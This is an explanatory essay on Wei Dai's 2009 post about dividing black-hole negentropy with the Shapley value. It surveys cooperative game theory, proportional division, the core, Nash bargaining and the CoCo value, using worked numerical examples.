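# Wei Dai's "Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy" and cooperative game theory

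## The post and its worked example

"Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy" is a short essay that Wei Dai published on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality, on 16 July 2009. Its subtitle is "an Introduction to Cooperative Game Theory". Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can obtain by binding agreement and how their members might share it. In Dai's example, several people own matter and can get more out of it by putting it all into one black hole than by each using a separate one. Dai asks how they should divide the total, and answers with the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each person the average of what they would add to the group by joining it, taken over every order in which the group could form.

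Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++ and in 1998 proposed b-money, a digital currency that the bitcoin white paper later cited. The physics in his 2009 post came from an undated text on his website, listed in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, about black holes as heat sinks for advanced civilisations. He told readers that he had barely heard of cooperative game theory until a few weeks before, and wanted to give them a taste of it so that they could decide whether to learn more.

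### Two branches of game theory

Most LessWrong readers knew game theory through the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept silent. They can both foresee this and still be unable to avoid it, because neither can hold the other to a promise.

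That inability separates the two branches. In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) describes non-cooperative game theory as the study of individual players who can reach an agreement only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each player still has reason to keep it when the time comes. In cooperative game theory the actors are groups, and the theory assumes that a group has formed and can deliver certain payoffs to its members. The word "cooperative" is a little misleading. The players may be as selfish as the two suspects and may fight over every unit of the proceeds, but unlike the suspects, they can make binding agreements.

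When a reader complained that the post never defined its terms, Dai answered that an example would explain the difference better than the usual definition. He later tried defining cooperative game theory as the study of which agreements and outcomes will result when agreements to cooperate can be enforced. The enforcement might come from contract law, from commitments provably written into the agents' decision algorithms, or from the physics of the situation, as he thought it did in the black-hole case. But the physics seems to enforce only the contributions, since nobody can take back matter that has fallen into a black hole. Nothing about the hole makes the other owners hand over the shares they promised, so the division still needs some outside guarantee.

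The two branches also differ in how much they describe. A non-cooperative model specifies who moves when, what each player knows then and which strategies they can use. Serrano considers this both a strength, because the model can show how such details change the outcome, and a weakness, because its predictions may depend heavily on them. A cooperative model leaves out the moves and describes only what each group could achieve. This makes it much easier to apply to a bargain among members of a far-future civilisation, whose negotiating procedure nobody could write down today.

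Four definitions are enough to follow the example.

A *coalition* is any group of players who act together, from a single player up to everyone.

The *characteristic function* v gives the total value v(S) that each coalition S can secure. Three players can form seven coalitions, so seven numbers completely describe a three-player game.

*Transferable utility* is the assumption that players can pass value to one another one for one, like money. A single number can then describe what each coalition can achieve, because a coalition that secures 100 can split it however it likes. Without the assumption, one would have to list every combination of payoffs that each coalition's members could reach.

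A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the amount by which the coalition's value rises when that player joins.

Serrano points out that the characteristic function also assumes, less visibly, that players outside a coalition cannot prevent it from getting its v(S). About ten years after the post appeared, a comment beneath it quoted an economist's suggestion that this assumption is why economists make so little use of cooperative game theory. Unions and managements, rival firms and trading nations constantly affect one another, and a function that values each coalition in isolation cannot represent those effects. In Dai's example, the assumption means that owners who stay out of a joint black hole will not interfere with it.

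### The black-hole game

In Dai's civilisation, each person i owns matter of mass m_i. The owners have to divide *negentropy*, the gap between a system's present entropy (loosely, its disorder) and the most it could have. Irreversible activity produces entropy, and the universe's total entropy never falls, so a civilisation that wants to stay active needs somewhere to put the entropy it creates. Dai expects room for more entropy to be an advanced civilisation's main scarce resource. The example uses a square because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so doubling the mass quadruples the room.

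In suitable units, a coalition S whose members own a total mass of K can produce up to K² bits of entropy over its whole history, so v(S) = K². The post states this formula only for the whole population but also uses it for smaller groups in its calculations.

At least one reader thought that society wants matter in black holes and pays people for putting it there, but another commenter corrected this. The entropy of the final black hole matters as an upper limit, because it measures how much negentropy the owners had available from the start, provided they all end up pooling.

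Suppose Alice owns mass A and Bob owns mass B. Separately, they get A² and B² of negentropy. Together, they get (A + B)² = A² + B² + 2AB. The problem is deciding who should get the extra 2AB, which exists only because both of them joined.

Suppose Alice comes first and Bob second. Alice brings the value from zero to A², so her marginal contribution is A². Bob then raises it from A² to (A + B)², a marginal contribution of B² + 2AB. Whoever arrives last collects the entire joint gain. In the opposite order Bob's contribution is B² and Alice's is A² + 2AB. The Shapley value gives each of them the average over the two orders:

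- Alice: ½ × [A² + (A² + 2AB)] = A² + AB
- Bob: ½ × [(B² + 2AB) + B²] = B² + AB

The two shares add up to (A + B)². A commenter who had found the post confusing reworked the example with 3 kg for Alice and 2 kg for Bob. If Alice goes first, she contributes 9 and Bob contributes 16. If Bob goes first, he contributes 4 and Alice contributes 21. The averages are 15 for Alice and 10 for Bob. These orders are hypothetical, and averaging over them keeps the last arrival from getting all the credit for what the others made possible.

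For any number of owners, Dai gives the result and leaves out the algebra, which is short. Suppose that player i joins a group that already has a combined mass of K. The value goes from K² to (K + m_i)², so the marginal contribution is m_i² + 2m_iK. Only K depends on the order. Any other owner stands ahead of player i in exactly half of all the orders, so on average K is half of what everybody else owns. If M is the mass of all the owners together, that average is (M − m_i)/2. Substituting it for K gives

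m_i² + m_i(M − m_i) = m_i × M.

Each owner's share is their own mass times the total mass.

### Three owners

Let Alice own a mass of 1, Bob 4 and a third owner, Carol, 5. Alone they would have 1, 16 and 25 bits, which makes 42. Together they have a mass of 10 and therefore 100 bits. Of the possible pairs, Alice and Bob could secure 25, Alice and Carol 36, and Bob and Carol 81. Three people can arrive in six orders, with these marginal contributions:

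| Order of joining | Alice (1) | Bob (4) | Carol (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | 1 | 24 | 75 |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | 1 | 64 | 35 |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | 9 | 16 | 75 |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | 19 | 16 | 65 |
| Carol, Alice, Bob | 11 | 64 | 25 |
| Carol, Bob, Alice | 19 | 56 | 25 |
| **Average** | **10** | **40** | **50** |

In the first row, for instance, Alice creates a value of 1, Bob raises it to 25, and Carol raises it to 100. Every row adds up to 100, and so do the averages, which match the formula's results of 1 × 10, 4 × 10 and 5 × 10.

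Pooling creates 58 additional bits. Each pair of owners generates twice the product of their masses, which is 8 bits for Alice and Bob, 10 for Alice and Carol, and 40 for Bob and Carol. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally between the two members of the pair. Alice therefore gains 4 + 5 = 9 bits on top of the 1 she had, Bob gains 4 + 20 = 24 on top of 16, and Carol gains 5 + 20 = 25 on top of 25. Alice ends up with ten times what she could have had alone, while Carol ends up with twice as much. Carol still gains the most bits, but only one more than Bob, although her mass is a quarter larger than his.

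The post does not really argue that 10, 40 and 50 is a fair division. After giving the general formula, Dai asks "Seems fair, right?" and moves on to further reading. He says the Shapley value is well accepted because it has desirable properties, and names symmetry and additivity without defining or defending them. Symmetry requires that players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same share, and additivity requires that a player's shares in two games add up to that player's share in the combined game. Dai mentions that other solutions exist but names none, so the post leaves out the core (the divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving) and the Nash bargaining solution (which is based on what each side gains over having no deal). For the theory, he refers readers to Hervé Moulin's *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*, whose fifth chapter treats the Shapley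 value in detail, a free textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, and more specialised works.

Serrano says a rule of division can predict what the players will end up with or recommend a division that follows from principles accepted beforehand. He treats the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation, which fits the "fair division" in Dai's title. Nothing in the post supports reading 10, 40 and 50 as a forecast of what three hard bargainers would settle on.

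### How readers took it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, promoted the post immediately, citing its "obvious extreme importance". He added that, judging by its rating at the time, other people might need more explanation to find this as obvious as he did. The discussion also included the example of a corporation that forms on the fly around many internal projects, with no management to divide the income. Without an agreed rule, such a firm might break up, because every participant could regard themselves as the critical last ingredient and demand most of the money. In the table above, Carol and Bob could both make that claim, since Carol adds 75 of the 100 bits in two of the orders and Bob adds 64 in two others.

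Others were less impressed. One commenter wrote that the procedure looked more or less arbitrary, that Dai should give at least some rationale for it, and that the post would be stronger without the black holes. The first complaint is fair, because Dai gives little explanation in the post of why anyone should average over orders. He replied by pointing to Moulin's chapter and Wikipedia for the theory and other examples. He partly conceded the point about black holes. He said he had been thinking about the problem and had found a solution in cooperative game theory, and that it might not be ideal for teaching but had the advantage of being a "real-world" example. The commenter replied that it was far-future science fiction.

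The next day Dai published a second post, *The Popularization Bias*, which conceded that two new ideas "may be one too many for a single post" but defended both. Popular books had covered the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Nash equilibrium, and Hollywood had made a successful film about John Nash, but Dai knew of no popular account of cooperative game theory. Black holes mattered, he argued, because they implied that value probably grows faster than in proportion to material, so large gains from cooperation would follow directly from the laws of physics. A commenter replied that the game theory depends on neither black holes nor the exponent 2, since the same analysis would work with mass to the power of 1.5 and give slightly different numbers. The method does work with other exponents, but the formula m_i × M holds only when the exponent is 2.

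Dai also asked who had already heard of cooperative game theory, and several people had. One had never found it very interesting and preferred the black holes, though the Prisoner's Dilemma had, for a year or two, changed how this reader saw everything from littering to war. Another recalled learning about the Shapley value and pestering uninterested friends with it. Dai wondered whether he had "over-corrected" in his enthusiasm. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, the original post had drawn 34 comments by February 2018, while his post introducing updateless decision theory, published a month later, had drawn 142.

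His most useful reply was to a commenter who defended black holes as the obvious example for anyone who understands thermodynamics. Dai partly agreed, but listed caveats he had left out of the post. Some kinds of universe might offer better places to put entropy. The owners might also do better to divide the value they create by using up negentropy. That value need not be proportional to the number of bits, and in that case the 100 in the example would no longer be the right total to share. He also asked why individuals should own matter at all, since our intuitions about a fair division would change drastically without that premise.

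## Dividing by contribution: the Shapley value or proportional shares

If matter does have private owners, the best argument for giving Alice, Bob and Carol 10, 40 and 50 bits is a theorem Shapley proved in 1953. He listed four conditions that a rule of division should meet in every cooperative game. Dai names two of them in the post, symmetry (equal contributors get equal shares) and additivity (shares in separate games add up). The other two are efficiency (the shares add up to everything the full group can secure) and the null-player condition (a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing).

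The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) still introduces the value through the same list. Serrano finds the result surprising because none of the conditions, except perhaps the null-player condition, suggests marginal contributions.

The black-hole game shows how the conditions produce the answer. With three owners, the squared total expands to

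(m₁ + m₂ + m₃)² = m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + 2m₁m₂ + 2m₁m₃ + 2m₂m₃.

We can treat each term as a separate game. The term m₁² goes to any coalition that contains owner 1. Everyone else is a null player in that game, so owner 1 gets all of it. The term 2m₁m₂ goes only to coalitions that contain both owner 1 and owner 2. Neither can produce any of it without the other, so they are interchangeable even if their masses differ, and symmetry gives each of them m₁m₂. By additivity, owner 1 gets m₁² + m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ in total, which is m₁ times the total mass. This method avoids averaging over orders of joining. It works for any game, because every characteristic function is a sum of simpler games in which a coalition gets a fixed amount only if it contains every member of a particular group, although some of these amounts may be negative.

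This argument relies heavily on additivity, the condition that people doubt most. Dai wrote in the comments that every set of axioms for the Shapley value seems to include at least one that is not completely intuitive. He found symmetry and the null-player condition perfectly reasonable but was not so sure about additivity. Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience with less ethical content than the other conditions. One argument for additivity is that without it, the owners' shares could depend on whether their accountants record two projects separately or as one. Serrano also describes a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young that replaces additivity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games get the same share in both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley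 value.

### Squares and cubes

One reader of the post suggested a simpler rule, proportional allocation, which gives each owner a share of the negentropy equal to their share of the mass. In Dai's game this gives the same division as the Shapley value, because m_i/M × M² = m_i × M. The reader had noticed this and asked whether the two rules would still agree if negentropy depended on mass in some other way. Dai tried the cube of the mass, found that they did not, and called the difference "troubling".

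Other commenters then worked out exactly when the rules agree. Let u(x) be the value that a mass x yields, with u(0) = 0. If Alice owns A and Bob owns B, her Shapley share is ½[u(A) + u(A + B) − u(B)] and her proportional share is u(A + B) × A/(A + B). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

(A + B)[u(A) − u(B)] = (A − B)u(A + B).

This has to hold for all masses, including a B close to zero. Differentiate both sides with respect to B and then set B to zero. The left side becomes u(A) − A·u′(0) and the right side becomes A·u′(A) − u(A). Writing x for A, we get

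u′(x) = 2u(x)/x − u′(0),

and the solutions of this differential equation are

u(x) = C₁x + C₂x²

for any constants C₁ and C₂. The result extends to any number of owners. The linear part gives each owner C₁m_i and the squared part gives C₂m_iM, so both parts are proportional to the owner's mass. The commenter who solved the equation concluded that "Wei Dai just got lucky with that example."

Now suppose value grows with the cube of the mass, and Alice owns 2 units of mass and Bob owns 1. Alone they get 8 and 1. Together they get 27, so pooling creates 18. With two players, the Shapley value always splits the joint gain equally, which gives Alice 17 and Bob 10. Proportional allocation gives them 18 and 9, so Bob, the smaller owner, does better under the Shapley value. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 3, he does better under proportional allocation, which gives him about 1.73 rather than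 1.68.

To decide which division is fairer, Dai turned to Moulin's textbook and found a condition called Equal Impact, which requires that removing Bob change Alice's share by as much as removing Alice changes Bob's. In the cubic example, the Shapley value meets this condition. Alice's share falls from 17 to 8 without Bob, and Bob's falls from 10 to 1 without Alice, a loss of 9 for each. Under proportional allocation, Alice loses 10 and Bob loses 8. According to Dai's reading of Moulin, Equal Impact can replace the other axioms in deriving the Shapley value, but Dai was not sure that it was essential to fairness. With only two owners, Equal Impact means splitting the gain equally, so anyone who thinks Alice deserves more of the gain because she brought twice as much matter will reject both the condition and the Shapley division for that reason.

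### Giving matter to a friend

Dai then found a more specific reason to doubt the Shapley value. He suggested that a fair method should not let players increase their combined share by transferring their contributions to one another beforehand.

Under the same cubic rule, the Shapley value gives Alice 17, Bob 10 and Eve, who owns nothing, 0. If Alice gives Eve one unit of mass before the division, all three own 1 and each gets 9. Alice and Eve then have 18 between them instead of 17, and the extra 1 comes from Bob's share, though he has done nothing differently. If Eve gives Alice 8.5 of her 9, both women are better off than before the gift. Under proportional allocation, Alice and Eve together get 18 and Bob gets 9, with or without the gift.

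The gift works because cubing creates a gain that requires all three people. Three owners with a mass of 1 each produce 1 apiece alone, 6 more for each of the three pairs, and another 6 that requires all of them. When Alice held both units, Bob received half of the gain from combining his mass with hers. After the gift, he receives half of the gain from each pair he belongs to, but only a third of the three-way gain. Squared mass creates no three-way gain, so nobody can profit from such a transfer in Dai's original game. With an exponent of 1.5, Alice and Eve would do better to put both units in one person's name.

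In this example, only proportional allocation ensures that the gift makes no difference to Bob. After the gift the three owners are identical, so any rule that treats equals equally must give Bob 9. For the gift to make no difference to him, he must also have had 9 before it, which is his proportional share. One commenter sketched a general version of the argument, though the published theorem is older than the thread. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) considered rules under which no group can change its total by reallocating its members' contributions, a condition they credit to Moulin. They proved that with at least three people, only proportional division meets this condition while also sharing out the whole amount, giving nobody a negative share and giving nothing to those who contribute nothing. Their model covers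 cases where the amount to divide depends on the sum of the contributions, as it does with a black hole.

In the key step of the proof, the total mass is fixed. If one owner holds x + y and a partner holds nothing, the two must together get as much as they would holding x and y separately. An owner's share is therefore additive in mass, and an additive share that can never be negative has to be proportional. Another well-known rule fails the test, as the Shapley value does. It makes payments as equal as possible without paying anyone more than their claim. Ju and colleagues give the example of a bankrupt firm that has 6 left and owes three creditors 1, 3 and 3. The rule pays them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If a creditor owed 3 transfers 1 unit of its claim to the creditor owed 1, everyone gets 2, and the joint payment to those two creditors rises from 3.5 to 4.

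In *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) studied a related case, in which several players merge into one or one splits into several. They showed that the Shapley value can reward either. In one of their games, any one, two, three or four players can secure 1, 3, 6 or 9. Each of the four gets 2.25, but two who merge raise their joint share from 4.5 to about 4.67. In another game, one player can secure 1, two can secure 2, and all three can secure some larger amount, say 9. Each player then gets 3, but two who had merged would get only 5 between them, so they would gain by splitting up again. Knudsen and Østerdal also proved that no rule that ignores players' names can be safe against both merging and splitting. Their theorem concerns rules that use only the characteristic function, so it does not contradict the result about proportional shares, which also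 depend on the masses.

In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, Basteck and Huettner (2023) replaced additivity with two conditions about manipulation. A coalition must not gain by reducing its own worth, or by shifting worth among its members in ways that leave outsiders' marginal contributions unchanged. Together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition, these again single out the Shapley value. The second condition does not cover Alice's gift, because the gift changes what Bob contributes. Before it, he would raise Alice's value from 8 to 27, a contribution of 19, and afterwards he would raise it from 1 to 8, a contribution of 7. Basteck and Huettner also considered a stronger condition that covers such cases, but the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets it in all games is equal division, which would give Eve 9 for bringing nothing.

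One commenter replied to Dai that the Shapley value does allow this kind of gaming but gives equal weight to every possible coalition, so Alice and Eve have no special advantage. That is true of the formula, but Bob is still at a disadvantage if he has no partner like Eve.

### Measuring a contribution

A stronger reply is that proportional allocation requires a common measure of what each player put in, which the characteristic function does not provide. For black holes, that measure is mass. A firm has no common unit for a programmer's code and a lawyer's advice, but the Shapley value can still divide the income if someone can estimate what each group of employees would have earned on its own.

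A commenter asked whether the owners of matter should divide the negentropy in proportion to mass or to the negentropy that each contributes. *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) studies a rule that divides the total in proportion to what each player could secure alone. This rule doesn't use masses, but it gives very different results. In Dai's game with masses of 1, 4 and 5, the shares become about 2, 38 and 60. With cubed mass, Alice gets 24 for her 2 units and Bob gets 3 for his 1 unit. The division is also no longer immune to transfers, since Alice and Eve would get 18 between them if they held a unit each and 24 if one of them held both. The rule is undefined when nobody can secure anything alone. *Axiomatizations of the proportional Shapley value* proposes a hybrid for cases where these stand-alone amounts are plausible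 weights. Under this hybrid, if a player splits into two who together have the same impact on the game, the other players' payoffs don't change.

Shapley's theorem rules out proportional allocation only for someone who wants a single rule for all games. In games where people pool only matter, and more matter always yields more value, proportional allocation by mass meets all four of Shapley's conditions. It violates symmetry when we split the cubic game into pieces. One piece is worth 18 and requires both Alice and Bob, so symmetry requires giving them 9 each, while proportional allocation would give them 12 and 6. But no pool of matter would produce that piece by itself, since it is worth nothing to an owner acting alone. A commenter who preferred the Shapley value similarly argued that nobody can coherently extend proportional allocation to all games, because the axioms would force the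 measured "contributions" to become Shapley values. For owners who pool only matter and can freely give it to one another, this does not seem a strong reason to accept the Shapley value, which they can game. The case for the Shapley value is stronger when contributions differ in kind.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to such a case, dividing rewards among AI agents built on language models. In the simplest test, one agent has to lose 1 by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. Together they can gain 9, and separately nothing, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, and the agent who leaves has to give the other 5.5. The system combines a fixed format for proposals and replies, a prompt for each agent to consider during the task whether its planned action helps or harms the others, and a procedure for estimating contributions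 afterwards and negotiating the final shares. Agents without any negotiation consistently failed the test. With only the prompt, they cooperated but often divided the reward unfairly. The full system brought the shares close to the Shapley value.

A harder test put four agents in a game where they had to defeat a monster within ten turns. An attack earned an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earned 0.5, so each agent had a reason to neglect the work that kept the group alive. At the easiest level, the researchers calculated that the agent who most often drew the monster's attention should receive 29.52% of the reward. It got 25% with the prompt alone and 30% with the full system. At the hardest level, however, the full system gave the same agent 1.56 percentage points less than its expected share, while the prompt alone came within half a point.

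In a simulated software company, Hua and colleagues compared each role's reward with a benchmark based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a painting app, the programmer received 35%, within the benchmark range of 26.4–39.1%. For a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer received 25%, above the range of 5.0–11.7%. In the negotiations over the painting app, the programmer agent demanded 40%, arguing that "Without me, no app exists", and settled for 35%. LessWrong readers had imagined such a dispute in a firm without managers.

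However, the formula that Hua and colleagues print for the final estimate uses the same marginal contribution for every coalition, the amount the full group would lose without the agent. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so the formula treats every agent as the last to join. In Dai's three-owner game, it would give Alice, Bob and Carol claims of 19, 64 and 75 bits, a total of 158 when only 100 exist. The excess then has to be negotiated away, so the final shares may depend as much on bargaining as on Shapley's rule.

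### What to divide, and who owns it

Two of the caveats Dai added in the comments matter more once the two rules can disagree. One was that value might not be proportional to bits. Suppose the owners spend the negentropy on a common project whose value grows with the number of bits to the power of 1.5. Since the bits grow with the square of the mass, the value grows with its cube, and the owners again have to choose between a split of 17 and 10 and one of 18 and 9. If value grows only with the square root of the bits, it is proportional to mass, and pooling creates no additional value. If each owner instead spends their bits privately, and extra bits matter less to those who already have many, a bit is worth more to Alice with her 10 than to Carol with her 50. The owners can still transfer bits one for one, but not value, so the game no longer has transferable utility.

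The other caveat was the private ownership of matter, which both rules assume. It appears in the mathematics as the condition that someone who brings nothing gets nothing. Without that condition, the theorem of Ju and colleagues no longer singles out proportional allocation, because equal division is also safe against transfers, and so is any fixed mixture of the two. In the cubic example, with Alice holding 2, Eve 0 and Bob 1, an even mixture would give them 13.5, 4.5 and 9. People who consider matter a common inheritance could defend this division, or a fully equal one, but to give Eve anything they would have to drop Shapley's null-player condition.

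## Dividing by bargaining position: the core, Nash bargaining and threats

Owners who can make binding agreements can also refuse them, so an equal division of Dai's negentropy would probably fail. If Alice, Bob and Carol own masses of 1, 4 and 5, each would get about 33.3 of the 100 bits. Bob and Carol would get 66.7 between them, but they could make 81 in a black hole of their own, so they would do better to leave Alice out. On this view, a division has to reflect what people could get without the agreement, regardless of what anyone thinks they deserve.

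### The core

The *core* is the set of divisions that share out the whole total and under which no coalition could do better by leaving. The economist Francis Edgeworth called such divisions "final settlements" in 1881. According to Serrano, we should not expect a division outside the core where any group is free to form.

In Dai's game, Alice needs at least the 1 bit she could get alone. Bob and Carol need at least 81 between them, which leaves Alice at most 19. By the same reasoning, Bob can get anything from 16 to 64 and Carol anything from 25 to 75, as long as the three shares add up to 100. The Shapley shares of 10, 40 and 50 are the midpoints of these ranges because negentropy depends on the square of the mass. An owner of mass m out of a total M can get between m² and m² + 2m(M − m), and the midpoint is mM. If negentropy depended on the cube of the mass, three owners of one unit each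 could get between 1 and 19, with a midpoint of 10, but the Shapley value would give each of them 9.

The Shapley value lies in the core here because the game is *convex*, meaning that each owner adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one. If the owners join in any order and each takes their marginal contribution, Bob and Carol get at least 81 between them, because Alice's presence can only increase what they add. The same holds for every other coalition, so the division in every row of the table of joining orders is in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions, and any average of divisions in the core is also in the core.

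The core does little to settle the dispute over cubed mass. If Alice owns 2 units and Bob 1, she can get anything from 8 to 26, a range that includes both her Shapley share of 17 and her proportional share of 18. Proportional allocation by mass is in the core whenever a larger pool yields at least as much per unit of mass as a smaller one.

In other games the core can be very narrow. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the standard example of two people who each own a left glove and a third who owns a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. If either left-glove owner received anything, the other two could leave and share it, so the only division in the core is 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley value gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, because each left-glove owner completes a pair in only one of the six joining orders, arriving second, just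 after the right-glove owner. The game is not convex, because a left glove adds 1 to a coalition that has only the right glove but nothing to one that also has a left glove.

The core can also be empty. Suppose three people can secure 1 together, any two of them can secure the same amount, and nobody can secure anything alone. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair's shares must add up to at least 1, so the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 3. But each person belongs to two pairs, so those totals add up to only 2. Whatever the three agree, two of them can do better by leaving. The Shapley value still gives each person a third, but any two could leave and get half each.

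Bargaining can lead to the Shapley value under the right rules. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen player proposes a division, and a proposer whose offer fails may have to leave with nothing. In the simplest version, a rejected proposer always leaves. If Alice proposes, she has to offer Bob and Carol the 36 and 45 they would expect without her, and keeps 19. If Bob proposes, he offers Alice 6 and Carol 30, and keeps 64. If Carol proposes, she offers Alice 5 and Bob 20, and keeps 75. Each has an equal chance of proposing, so their average shares are 10, 40 and 50. Under these rules, the Shapley value is a prediction of what the owners will get on average as well as a recommendation, but real owners might well insist on different rules.

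### Nash bargaining

John Nash's rule, from 1950, starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each player gets if no agreement is reached. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over that point. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The players never settle for an agreement when another would be better for all of them.
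- Players in identical positions get equal amounts.
- Restating a player's utility on a different scale makes no difference to the agreement.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen makes no difference either.

The last condition is the most contentious. An option that strongly favours one player might strengthen that player's bargaining position even if nobody expects to choose it, but the condition rules out any such effect. One defence is that without the condition, the result could depend on which options someone happened to list.

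The third condition has a less obvious drawback. Garrido-Merchán considers two people dividing a pie, one whose utility equals their share and one whose utility is the square root of theirs. Nash's rule gives the first person two thirds. The second person gets less because much of their benefit comes from the first few slices. Owners of matter who value each additional bit less than the one before would be at the same disadvantage.

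If Dai's owners value every bit equally and can transfer bits freely, the product is largest when they all gain the same amount. If each would use a separate black hole without an agreement, Nash's rule splits the surplus of 58 equally, giving Alice about 20.3, Bob 35.3 and Carol 44.3. Alice gains about 19.3 bits from the agreement, compared with 9 under the Shapley value. But Bob and Carol together get only 79.7, less than the 81 they could make without her. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that all cooperation ends if Alice refuses.

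Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, keep Nash's product but exclude any division that a smaller group could improve on. If Bob and Carol can divide their 81 however they like, Alice can get no more than 19 in the core. She gets the full 19, and Bob and Carol gain equally, so the shares are 19, 36 and 45.

Under this rule, an outside option affects the shares only if the players would otherwise use it. If Alice and Bob could make 50 bits together instead of 25, the shares would still be 19, 36 and 45, because Alice and Bob already get 55 between them. Under the Shapley value, Carol would lose more than 8 bits, although nobody has more reason to leave than before.

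Vohra and Ray also require a breakaway group to divide its proceeds by the same rule. Bob and Carol would then get 36 and 45 bits if they left, and their threat to leave is credible only if both would gain. Giving Bob 36 or Carol 45 is therefore enough to keep the group together. The best division is then 20 for Alice, 36 for Bob and 44 for Carol, or equally well 20, 35 and 45. In either case Bob and Carol together get 80 bits, one fewer than if they left.

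### When outsiders gain or lose

All these calculations assume that what Bob and Carol can make together does not depend on what Alice does. In a later comment, Dai linked this assumption to economists' limited use of cooperative game theory, quoting *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?* (2016) by the Harvard economist Eric Maskin. Maskin complains that even the theories that allow for effects between coalitions usually assume that everyone will end up in one group.

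His counterexample has three players who can produce public goods. Players 1 and 2 can make 12 for themselves, 1 and 3 can make 13, and 2 and 3 can make 14. All three together can make 24. A player who stays out while the other two cooperate still gets 9.

Suppose the players arrive in numerical order, and player 1 tries to sign up the others. If player 2 refuses, the two of them will compete for player 3. Player 1 would bid up to 4, because a partnership with player 3 makes 13 and player 1 would get 9 by losing the bidding. Player 2 would bid up to 5, and so wins by paying 4 and keeps 10. Player 1 therefore has to offer player 2 at least 10 to join. Player 3 then wants the 9 it could get by staying out. That would leave player 1 with 5 of the 24, so player 1 does better to let the others form a pair and get 9 for free. The three end up with a total of 23 instead of 24.

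de Clippel and Serrano (2008) studied Maskin's bargaining procedure and found that everyone does join when coalitions have no effect on outsiders or harm them. Inefficient outcomes can occur when coalitions benefit outsiders. Without any such effects, averaging the payoffs over all orders of arrival gives the Shapley value, so for Dai's original game the procedure supports his answer.

Vohra and Ray find the same difficulty in a model of three countries that reduce pollution. When the countries are identical, full cooperation gives each about 3.464. A country that leaves while the other two keep cooperating gets about 3.495, because it still benefits from their efforts. The remaining two get about 2.886 each, which is less than before but more than the 2.667 they would get if they also separated. The country that leaves can therefore count on them to keep cooperating. The countries can make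 binding agreements and pay one another, but no division of the total gives every country enough to stay.

Dai's owners have no such temptation if a black hole benefits only those who put matter into it. But they might be able to harm one another, a possibility the characteristic function also leaves out.

### The price of a threat

Diffractor, a pseudonymous contributor to the Alignment Forum, took up this problem in *Unifying Bargaining*, a 2022 sequence of posts. The sequence starts with a rule by Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai called the CoCo value, short for "cooperation/competition". The rule covers two players who can pay each other and may be able to hurt each other. It splits their game into a cooperative part, in which both try to maximise their joint income and each gets half, and a competitive part, in which each tries to maximise half the difference between their own income and the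 other's. A player's CoCo value is the sum of their results from the two parts.

In Diffractor's example, Alice and Bob sell hot dogs. Alice would earn 200 alone at the beach or 100 alone at the airport, and Bob would earn half as much as Alice in either place. If they choose the same place, each earns half as much as they would alone there. They make the most when Alice takes the beach and Bob the airport, for a total of 250, so the cooperative part gives each of them 125. In the competitive part both go to the beach, where Alice earns 100 and Bob 50. Half the difference, 25, moves from Bob's share to Alice's, so Alice should end up with 150 and Bob with 100. She therefore pays him 50 to work at the airport.

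The CoCo value resembles the Shapley value. With two players, Alice's Shapley share is half of what she and Bob can make together, plus half the difference between what she could make alone and what Bob could make alone. The CoCo value replaces that difference with the result of a contest between them. For more players, Diffractor applies the Shapley formula to contests between each coalition and everyone outside it.

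When the players cannot pay each other, the argument uses an imaginary currency to put their utilities into a common unit. At any efficient agreement, the exchange rate is the amount of utility Bob loses when Alice gains a small amount. A solution is an agreement at which the CoCo value, calculated in this currency, requires no payment. If the players can only agree or fall back on fixed disagreement payoffs, this gives the Nash bargaining solution. Diffractor later found that John Harsanyi had reached the same general solution in 1963 while extending Nash's rule to games without a fixed disagreement point.

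The CoCo value, the Shapley value and the Nash solution are special cases of one rule, but they apply to different situations, so the sequence's summary could mislead by calling them "all equivalent". In Dai's game, the Shapley value gives Alice 10 and Nash's rule gives her 20.3, because the Shapley calculation allows pairs to cooperate and the Nash calculation does not. If no pair could gain anything by pooling, the Shapley value would also give her 20.3. Harsanyi's solution is not the only candidate for a general rule, since Serrano lists it as one of three main ways to extend the Shapley value to games without transferable utility.

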